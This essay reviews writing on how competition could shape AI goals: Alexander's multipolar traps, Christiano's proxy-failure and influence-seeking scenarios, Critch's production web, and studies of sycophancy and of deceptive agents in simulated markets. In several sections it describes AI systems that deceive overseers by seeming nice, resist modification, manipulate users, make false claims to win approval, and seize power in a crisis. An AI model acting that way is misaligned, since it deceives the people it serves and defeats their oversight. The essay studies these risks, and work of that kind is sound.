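# How economic competition could shape the goals of AI systems: multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment

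## 2014 to 2016: how competition can destroy what every competitor values

Companies and governments are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI). Several writers on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, argue that this competition may determine what goals AI systems end up pursuing, even if no one chooses the result. They focus on how designers affect one another, while much AI safety research is about whether the designers of a single system can give it the goals they intend. A firm might prefer to build a cautious system but still release a reckless one because its rivals have done so and are taking its customers. If the firm refuses and goes bankrupt, only the reckless systems remain.

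Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, a police force that wants less crime may track reported crime, which can fall either because there is less crime or because victims stop reporting it. A multipolar world has many powerful actors, none of which controls the rest.

The best-known statement of the worry, Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), is mostly about human societies and discusses AI only in its later parts. Alexander, a psychiatrist, published it on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The title refers to a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, is the reason people live among prisons and smokestacks when the world could be fair. Alexander thinks bad systems persist without any such agent, because everybody inside them responds sensibly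 to incentives that everybody else creates.

### The fish farms

His clearest example comes from an older piece, a long argument with libertarians that he later reposted as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical fish farms, each with a different owner, share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

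Then a farmer named Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300, suffers $1 of damage from his own waste, and earns $999. The other farmers' earnings drop to $699. They notice how well Steve is doing and start switching off their filters too. If *n* farms run no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *n* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *n*.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
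|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

A farmer gains $299 by switching off their filter, whatever the others do, while the neighbours together lose up to $999. Once more than 300 farmers pollute, even the polluters earn less than they would if everyone filtered, but none of them would gain by switching their filter back on alone.

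A voluntary agreement does not obviously help. In the FAQ, Steve persuades everyone except Mike to sign a pact, but Mike then earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact falls apart. Each farmer has some reason to sign, but would do better if only the others signed. Dividing the lake into private plots fails because waste drifts across the boundaries. Steve finally solves the problem by declaring himself King of the Lake and threatening anyone who does not filter. Alexander compares this to the cod fishery off eastern Canada, which collapsed even though the fishermen had heard the warnings, because none of them wanted to catch less and leave the fish to competitors.

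Alexander calls cases like this multipolar traps, and his essay lists fourteen. In each, people compete for one thing and get a chance to do better at it by sacrificing something else they all value. Those who take the chance pull ahead, and the others copy them or drop out. Eventually everyone is in about the same relative position as before, but without the thing they sacrificed.

A value can disappear because competitors copy a rival who abandons it, or because those who keep it drop out. The fish farmers choose to pollute, and could in principle change their minds. In another of the essay's examples, rats arrive on an empty island, live well and make art until their numbers reach what the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Its descendants eventually replace the rats who make art, even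 if none of those rats chooses to stop. Alexander describes cut-throat markets in the same way. A garment manufacturer who would like to pay workers more goes out of business, and one who pays less takes over the orders. Where competition is weaker, as among scientists who keep using poor statistical methods because their journals reward striking results, he expects waste and stagnation but not a decline to bare subsistence.

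### What holds the traps back

Art still exists because other forces have limited this kind of competition. Alexander names four of them, and he expects technology to weaken them all.

The simplest restraint on competition is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, so for a while they don't have to fight over it. Alexander thinks modern people live in a similar period, which the economist Robin Hanson has called the "dream time". It lasts only while resources grow faster than the population. A human baby takes nine months to make and about eighteen years to raise. Digital minds that could copy themselves would not have this delay, and the ones that copied fastest could use up the surplus.

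Physical limits also stop some races to the bottom early. A slaveholder who starves his slaves or keeps them from sleeping gets less work out of them, so even an unscrupulous one has a reason to feed them and let them sleep. Drugs and tracking devices would loosen that limit, and robots that need neither food nor sleep would remove it.

Many competitions also reward people for serving others, which matters more for the later debate about AI. Alexander imagines a coffee plantation in Ethiopia whose owners would sacrifice anything for a small advantage. They can't let the coffee get too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and they can't cut wages too far, or Ethiopians will stop working there. Profit is therefore a proxy for the welfare of customers and workers, but the link breaks easily. The owners could find a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing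 the cause. Or they could buy a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than any person. They would then have no use for the workers, who without wages couldn't buy much either. Alexander expects machines to replace more and more skilled workers, until businesses have no reason to serve most people. He sees the same weakness in democracy, where better propaganda can let politicians win votes without governing well.

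Coordination is the only one of the four he considers a good reason for hope. It requires an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments have both, as do students who agree to shun classmates who cheat, on a smaller scale. But officials compete for jobs and votes, and that competition can trap them too. Technology helps people organise, but it also lets them trade in ways that no authority can trace or stop. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would almost by definition hold most of the power, and people could not make it keep an agreement.

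Alexander therefore looks for a coordinator that has no competitors. He considers a monarch, but objects that the country would then depend on one person's whims. (Real monarchs also face competition, because they have to keep their generals and officials loyal.) A well-run, walled-off community fails too, because outsiders who accept fewer restraints can outproduce or conquer it. He settles on a "Gardener", a superintelligence that holds human values and is strong enough to suppress every rival permanently. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes machines designing smarter machines so quickly that one system could end up far ahead of everything else. Alexander thinks humanity would be in even deeper trouble if several systems got there together. His remedy therefore requires a single system that is both far ahead of all others and aligned, but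 he offers no method for aligning it, and a dominant system with bad values would be just as permanent.

### An economy without people

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander considered a future in which no single winner pulls far ahead and companies automate one at a time. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders want a comfortable retirement, and at the end of the chain a mother wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the people involved at every stage have human purposes.

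Now the company replaces the inventor with a search algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business-running software. Each step raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If the same happens everywhere, the economy can keep building mines, railways and factories, and keep growing by every usual measure, though it no longer serves anyone. In 2021, Andrew Critch described a more detailed version, the "production web".

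In the smallest such economy that Alexander can think of, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade with each other forever. He then gives reasons to doubt that one would start. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones had to sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of trade should end in some human want. Ownership should also end in human shareholders. And since people have no demand for a closed loop, nobody would pay to set one up. One could still start by accident, and he gives the example of two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million. He also worries that with a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a consumer, each slightly off target, the last could end up serving nothing that a person wants.

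This is a fairly strong rebuttal of the loop, but it does not affect the essay's better point. Even if people own everything, they would have to control companies run by software whose goal is to make money. People want those companies to make money without doing harm, which is much harder to measure. Regulators already struggle with human executives who hunt for loopholes. With machine executives, Alexander says, regulating companies becomes the problem of aligning AI. He expected superintelligence to arrive in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it, so he did not offer the scenario as a forecast.

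### Is real competition that fierce?

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer in the same circle of blogs, objects that the world does not look the way Alexander's argument implies. He answers each of Alexander's fourteen cases from experience. Poison is not regularly found in coffee. People in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often cooperate. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, most countries spend a moderate share of their income on arms, and local governments routinely pass rules that businesses dislike.

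Mowshowitz argues that Alexander's logic needs perfect competition, meaning a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information and no transport costs. Those conditions push the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, so a seller has nothing left over to spend on kindness or art. Real markets fall well short of this. In the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except the quality that competition rewards. He concludes that competition must be imperfect, since plenty of value survives. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a later post that builds on his, adds that uncertainty also helps, because when conditions keep changing, no single strategy is the most efficient one for everyone to converge on.

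Another critique, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, suggests that people could escape these traps if they were 95% selfish instead of wholly selfish. The fish farm example gives some reason to doubt this. If a 95% selfish farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, the $999 of damage to his neighbours counts as about $50 to him. He gains $299 by switching off his filter, so he still does it. To keep it on, he would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about thirty cents. Mild goodwill therefore solves some traps, but not those where the harm is spread widely and each person gains a lot by causing it.

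Mowshowitz's list is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence against Alexander's forecast. Alexander also held that the traps are in check for now, and Mowshowitz concedes that his reassurance would not hold against artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people in all kinds of mental work. Both men expect the protections to fail against a strong enough optimiser, but they disagree about how much to despair over the years before that happens.

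### Waste, and values that lose

In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (July 2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, distinguishes two problems in Alexander's essay that need separate treatment. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. The fish farms and arms races are both examples. Such traps are hard to escape in practice, but every party, including Steve, would want to. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this problem because better technology may make it easier for rivals to commit to a deal.

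The other problem remains even when nobody wastes anything. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, discusses the assumption that people with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use, and so suffer no built-in disadvantage. Christiano supports it with an argument he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, split into 99 groups that are each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans keep 99% of the total. Taylor's argument is about games with a fixed total to divide, and it does not cover a rival who can threaten to destroy part of that total.

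The assumption is plausible when the rivals want resources for some further purpose. A person who wants to fill the universe with happiness and an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips can behave identically for a very long time, and differ only in what they finally build. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that values growth and consumption for their own sake and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1% sooner. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy could not copy that strategy, because it would destroy the galaxy. Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie or steal, stop to reflect while others act, or have fragile human bodies to protect.

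This argument does not depend on people keeping their jobs. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard does not do the guarding, but the guard's work still serves the parent's concern for the child. AI systems might do all the work while human values determine its purpose. Alexander's coffee pickers lose their wages either way. Whether their values still have influence depends on who directs the robots and, if Carlsmith is right, on whether those values are a competitive disadvantage even when the machines are perfectly aligned.

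The two cases need different remedies. An enforced filter rule makes every fish farmer richer, so a government that imposes one is doing what they all want. A locust has no reason to accept a deal, because it wants the waste itself. Restraining locusts would mean forbidding anyone to create them, or limiting how fast anyone may expand, reproduce or arm. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but he says it frightens him because such powers could produce tyranny or permanent stagnation. He also admits that the example is a little unfair, because he gets to pick the rival. Some conceivable set of values probably has an edge over good ones, but the competitors that actually appear may not include the worst.

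One commenter on the talk doubts that locusts would win much even if they appeared, and puts the chance that defence in space is easier than attack at about 80%. Distances are vast and travel takes a lot of resources, so whoever reaches a star system first could hold it by devoting a small fraction of its resources to defence. On that estimate, ignoring locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's expected value, which is still a great deal. The commenter concedes that the most efficient large structures may be easy targets, in which case defenders would have to build something worse. The argument depends on distance, so it doesn't apply to firms that sell to the same customers or states that share a border.

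## 2019: Christiano on measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes how people could lose control of the future because some goals are easier to measure than others. He assumes that developers have failed at intent alignment, meaning they can't build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Competition makes the results of that failure worse and harder to reverse, but it is not the only cause, whereas a multipolar trap can't arise without it.

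Christiano expects an AI catastrophe to involve many systems spread through business and government. He thinks the usual picture, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and overpowers everyone, is probably wrong. In the slow half of his scenario, the systems pursue measurable targets until those targets no longer serve anyone. In the fast half, some of the systems turn out to be seeking power, and a crisis lets them keep it.

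### Getting what you measure

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, count which ones work and send more of those, without understanding why they work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick count shows whether the help succeeded, so the campaigner has to understand the question herself. Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these and harder-to-measure goals, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

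One of his examples, which he only outlines, is policing. To fill in the details, suppose a city wants its residents to be safe. It can count complaints and ask people how safe they feel, so it trains its AI systems to improve those two figures. At first the systems do this by preventing crime. Once the easy gains run out, they keep improving the figures by hiding police failures, discouraging complaints, and eventually manipulating or coercing residents.

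For a while people can fix this. A newspaper exposes the hidden failures, and the city adds an audit or bans the worst tactics. But each fix depends on somebody understanding what the systems are doing. As the systems become more complex, choosing better targets becomes too hard for people without help, so the city gives that job to AI too. That AI also learns by trial and error, so it too needs a measurable target, such as how satisfied officials are with the audits, which recreates the original problem. Christiano adds that millions of systems would by then be pursuing the existing targets, and together they would work against any large reform.

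Competition matters most at this stage. A country that slows down its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily, so few will slow down for long. People may also never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for some time.

The argument also weakens one of Alexander's reassurances, that an automated economy would still belong to human shareholders. In Christiano's scenario, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have changed it.

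### When a proxy starts to do harm

An invented example shows how a proxy can work well at first and then do harm. A police chief has 10 units of effort to split between crimes that victims usually report (*x* units) and crimes that they usually don't (*y* units). The true value of the work is √*x* + √*y*, so the first units spent on either kind of crime do the most good, but the proxy includes only *x*.

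| *x* | *y* | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Between (2, 8) and (5, 5), the proxy score and the true value rise together, so anyone who checked would conclude that the proxy works. After (5, 5), the true value falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a general version of this. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the goal they give a robot mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its goal will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering one of them further to raise one that its goal mentions.

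That need not be a disaster, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which they don't. The condition is roughly that any change to the world, if continued in the same direction, must eventually become either impossible or very bad. The robot will then eventually drive true value below any given level, provided that some neglected attribute can fall far enough. In the paper's example, the designers of a website that ranks posts care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two. True value rises, levels off and then falls below where it began, and the same happens when they reward any other pair of the four.

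In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the neglected attribute may have a floor that prevents serious harm. In one of his examples, which meets the condition, pursuing the proxy to the end raises true value from 4 to about 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

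Neth proposes a simpler test, called Actual Balance. If some attribute that the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and every achievable world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's, then pursuing the proxy far enough will leave people worse off than doing nothing. The police chief's starting point of (2, 8) passes the test because unreported crime gets 8 units, and no split that gives it nothing is worth more than 3.16. But if the chief had started with one unit on each kind of crime and eight units idle, the true value would have been 2, and even (10, 0) would be an improvement. Whether a crude target does harm therefore depends partly on how good things were before.

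These results support Christiano's claim that proxies diverge from their purpose, but only in the long run, and they don't show how long that takes. Neth also points out that the model leaves out strategic interaction; the failure occurs in it with a single robot that has no rivals.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person who can keep changing the robot's goal can keep gaining, if the robot wastes nothing and the goal always covers the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the police example, the chief would reward work on reported crime up to (5, 5) and then stop. The person must see the true state of the world, know what matters most in it, and step in often enough to keep up with the robot. Christiano expects people to lose these abilities. One commenter on his essay was more hopeful, because people could also use AI to improve their own reasoning. They disagree about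 whether oversight can improve as fast as the systems it has to check, and the theorem doesn't resolve this.

### Would people let it happen?

Grue_Slinky, a user of the forum LessWrong, raised three doubts about the slow half of the story in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019). The best of them is historical. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he took vinegar off the list of foods, the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to common sense. Grue_Slinky thinks people usually apply new tools too widely, notice the silly results and stop.

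Grue_Slinky also saw no sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of 2019, although machine learning was already widely used. Grue_Slinky found it unclear why reliance on measurable goals should matter more than the technology's other weaknesses, such as its need for enormous datasets.

Commenters had reasonable answers to most of this. Dantzig's computer only gave advice, and he could decline to drink the vinegar. A system that acts by itself may do damage before anyone notices, and its mistakes may be subtler. Another commenter thought the scenario applied only once AI ran most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it, so its absence in 2019 proved little. The same person expected machine learning to overcome its other weaknesses, and thought the ability most likely to remain missing was doing what people mean instead of what they measure. That last answer is only a forecast, and the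 reply about the economy has the weakness that evidence couldn't count against the theory for a long time.

Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives five reasons why people who notice the problem late might not turn back. Firms and politicians who give up AI fall behind those who keep it. People who profit from it lobby against restrictions. Favorable statistics make it hard for people to agree that there is a problem. Workers lose the skills they would need to take over again. Finally, the systems themselves may resist by manipulating people or obstructing attempts to modify the AI.

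Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and at first trade made the Māori richer. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Later they took land by confiscation and war. Competition between tribes caused much of the early loss of land, though the British also had their own aims and an army.

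Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, thought the parallel surprisingly good. But he expected people to get stuck mainly because they would depend on AI and the systems would resist, and less because of competition. He also questioned one of Clarke's present-day examples, the American police departments that keep using prediction software biased against people of colour. Clarke blamed short-term incentives, since the software is cheap and the departments have crime targets. Shah wasn't sure that someone with full control and a long view would choose the alternative of more crime, higher costs and purely human bias. Clarke accepted the point, but worried that using such software now could make worse uses harder to refuse later.

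Clarke and Shah also disagreed about whether machines make it easier to hide manipulated figures. Clarke thought they do, because people who manipulate crime statistics tend to get caught, while machine-learning systems are hard to inspect. Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so not much changes if AI replaces employees one at a time. Clarke conceded that this was closer to Christiano's scenario, but said that if a less transparent arrangement worked better, competition would push institutions toward it.

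### Systems that seek influence

In the second half of the essay, training produces AI systems that seek influence instead of just pursuing the targets people gave them, as they did in the first half. Developers try out a huge number of possible behaviours and keep whatever scores well. Suppose one of these behaviours comes from a system that understands its situation and aims to increase its own power. Its best strategy is to score well, because developers give more responsibility to systems that do. Developers therefore can't tell it apart from a system that aims only to do the job by looking at their scores.

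Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, and few goals match what its designers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that roughly does the right thing before any system is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

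One critic pointed to an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game and collected power-ups instead of finishing the race, without trying to hide this from the people watching. The critic asked why, if bad goals lead to clever deception, the AI had not raced properly to win their trust. Christiano answered that he was mostly worried about a different case, in which a designer sets a perfectly good goal but selection may still favour a system whose own aim is influence. Competition between companies can similarly favour the ones obsessed with growth.

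Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, they reward seeming nice. Catching a deceptive system requires an inspector that understands more than the system does. Once AI systems are cleverer than people, the inspector has to be an AI too, and it is subject to the same selection for seeming nice.

For a long time these systems would be useful, because being useful gains them influence. The danger comes when people depend on them so much that they could not recover if many failed at once. Christiano imagines a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack that makes a few systems misbehave. Their failures disrupt other systems, people panic, and the failures spread. Systems that had cooperated because it gained them influence now gain more by seizing what they can. People could also lose control more quietly, for example if a general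 gives an order and the automated army ignores it.

Another commenter doubted this account because the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse. World leaders could probably wreck the world by all launching coups on the same day, but they don't, partly because they would struggle to coordinate. A reply cited China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without strong agreement among themselves. A correlated breakdown is therefore possible, but the essay explains little about which systems would have to fail or why people couldn't stop them one by one. A later reader who returned to the essay for concrete examples found it too vague and became less confident in the scenario.

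Carl Shulman, who also commented on the essay, objected that its mild language hid the role of force. An article in Vox had taken the slow half to mean that people would become irrelevant but survive. Shulman pointed out that any effective army would by then consist of machines, so AI systems in conflict with humanity could take what they wanted. Christiano agreed that this was an important part of the second half and that he had understated how it ends. He did not want to emphasise robot armies, because he thought humans would lose control before such armies could defeat a united humanity. In the slow half, he expects developers to manage the easier task of building machines that don't kill people. Shulman thought this in-between world would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage and people without it would lose nearly everything.

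In the same exchange, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. *What failure looks like* describes the cases where they don't.

### Evidence from a chatbot and from simulated markets

An event in 2025 bears on Grue_Slinky's complaint that nothing like this had happened. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. Together with other changes, this reward seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

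OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the good results over the testers' doubts. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release, and later promised to let such doubts block a launch even when other results are good. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

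This is a clear real-world case of a proxy failing, but people noticed within days because they could still read the answers and see what was wrong. Christiano also expected repairs to work at this stage, so the episode can't show whether they will stop working later. It is weak evidence about competition, because OpenAI doesn't mention its rivals and a company without any would still want its users to press thumbs-up. The update also combined several changes, and OpenAI says only that user feedback likely made matters worse.

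In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) directly tested the effect of training models to win over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winners. In one method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. They instructed the models to stay truthful and used a separate model to check the results for false claims.

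The table gives the results for the method that used the audience's thoughts. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the original in 55% of contests.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
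| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. Some of these claims were minor. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material, and another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The paper's headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and Llama's rate on the same task fell. Some of the other headline pairs combine results from different models or training methods, so they don't show how much harm accompanied any one model's gains.

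El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. The average gains in win rate were larger, but the harm was smaller and less consistent. Election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. How much a model gains by lying apparently depends a good deal on its audience.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions. In 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, participants chose the trained Llama model's version as the one more likely to make them buy, so the persuasive skill carried over from simulated customers to people. But nobody spent any money, received the wrong product or left an angry review, and El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims. The rivals in training were also two drafts by the same model, and a monopolist who trained on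 the same feedback would presumably get the same result. The experiment shows how training a model to win approval can change its behavior, and competition is one reason a company might train a model that way.

Two studies from 2026 put AI systems in markets with rivals. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed each other. Nobody prompted them to deceive, but 12.6% of their 2,583 emails were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims that the agents could have checked. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when their stock was low or when they had just received a misaligned email. That fits the idea that pressure and bad examples increase dishonesty. But the study covered only one competitive setting, so it doesn't show how honest the same agents would be without competitors.

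*Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a simulated price war in which five AI-run firms sell the same product for 365 days and each customer buys from the cheapest firm they can see. Different language models behaved very differently in the same market. Adding firms designed to steady prices cut the bankruptcy rate to 13–20% in the easiest setting. When customers could compare more firms, which made competition fiercer, the rate stayed above 65% even with five price-steadying firms. Agents given targeted training did better than the leading general-purpose models.

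## 2021: Critch's automated companies and the dispute over whether aligned AI would prevent the outcome

Christiano's catastrophe begins with a failure of intent alignment. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that progress on intent alignment won't be enough to prevent catastrophe while the systems' owners keep competing. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several short stories in which AI leads to human extinction even though no single person, company or machine is the cause.

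### The production web

The main story starts with a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing technology firms turn it into software that analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle disputes for them. Companies start to replace managers with it, sometimes even the chief executive, and companies that keep their managers fall behind.

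The most automated companies also close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. They supply materials, property, construction and power, and they include a new kind of manufacturer that uses robots to build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web, and it can operate without any outside company. One company in it then develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

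People have little to complain about at this stage, because the web of companies sells them many goods cheaply. But each company now aims, roughly, to maximise production in its industry. Its exact goal emerged as developers tuned its software for good business results, and nobody can read that goal in the code. Because banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts can't help much, since antitrust law depends on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.

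Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the factories for their basic needs and the factories are well defended, so the companies no longer have to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Alexander doubted that anyone would pay to set up his "ascended economy", a loop of companies that serves nobody. In Critch's version, nobody has to pay to set up such a loop, because the companies serve human customers well until they no longer need those customers.

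### A process that survives changes of cast

Critch retells the story with different details, but people lose control in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. A much faster version starts with software that brokers deals in a new digital currency. Within a year it is giving away houses and cars, partly to discourage people from regulating it, and in the second year factories that build more factories begin to cover the Earth.

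Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one friend gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front and choose the route. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone.

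Critch attributes this robustness to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does when a room gets too cold. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure. Companies that automate slowly lose business to faster ones, so the economy as a whole keeps automating. This happens whether managers or engineers are automated first, and whether old banks automate or new automated banks replace them. An observer could therefore predict the direction without knowing the order of events.

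Aligning or closing one company wouldn't be enough, because the competitive pressure would remain and another company could take over its role. Critch wants researchers to make individual systems care about human survival, but also to reduce the pressure and design more cooperative ways for companies and states to deal with each other. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he supports a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding good ways to control AI.

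Critch's stories illustrate how the outcome could stay the same when the actors change, but they can't establish that it would, because he keeps the competitive pressure strong in every version. He also cites policy research that found some industries have raced to the top on safety, or to the middle. How strongly competition pushes companies to drop human control is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between industries.

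### Why would an aligned company abandon its owners?

Christiano replied in the comments that a company run by aligned AI can automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other, and then use the proceeds as its shareholders wish. This is his strategy-stealing assumption applied to companies. He argued that competition already makes people work and save a great deal, yet most of what they produce still ends up as things that people want. In his view, competition can explain why the companies produce so much, but not why their owners stop benefiting. An aligned AI chief executive would warn the board about what was happening and, if food and oxygen ran short, would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity.

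Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. Companies try to raise the share price, which isn't always good for the people who own the shares. Shareholders in a profitable polluter, for example, may have to breathe its smoke.

Christiano also thought that preserving human values would cost very little. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income, while another reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of each owner's wealth is proportional to the fraction they reinvest, the loss is about 31%.

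That calculation assumes that both owners earn the same return, but Critch worried that the careless company would grow faster. If supervision halved a company's growth rate, the company would grow 100-fold in the time its rival grew 10,000-fold, and its size relative to the rival would fall by 99%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how far supervision slows a company, which neither of them had measured.

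Critch described how the supervision might end. At first, the board regularly meets with its automated chief executive to correct the company's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them more often. The software may warn that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can stop alone without losing ground. The boards fail to agree to stop together, and Critch suggested this is partly because of antitrust law.

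Christiano said that a system like this is misaligned. If it keeps the board happy while drifting from what the board really wants, or behaves well only when someone can check, it is in his view a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. A third commenter thought the answer depended on how much effort it took to correct the system in the meetings. The system was only slightly misaligned to begin with if a small team could correct it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fits better if the correction took a large part of the effort that went into training it.

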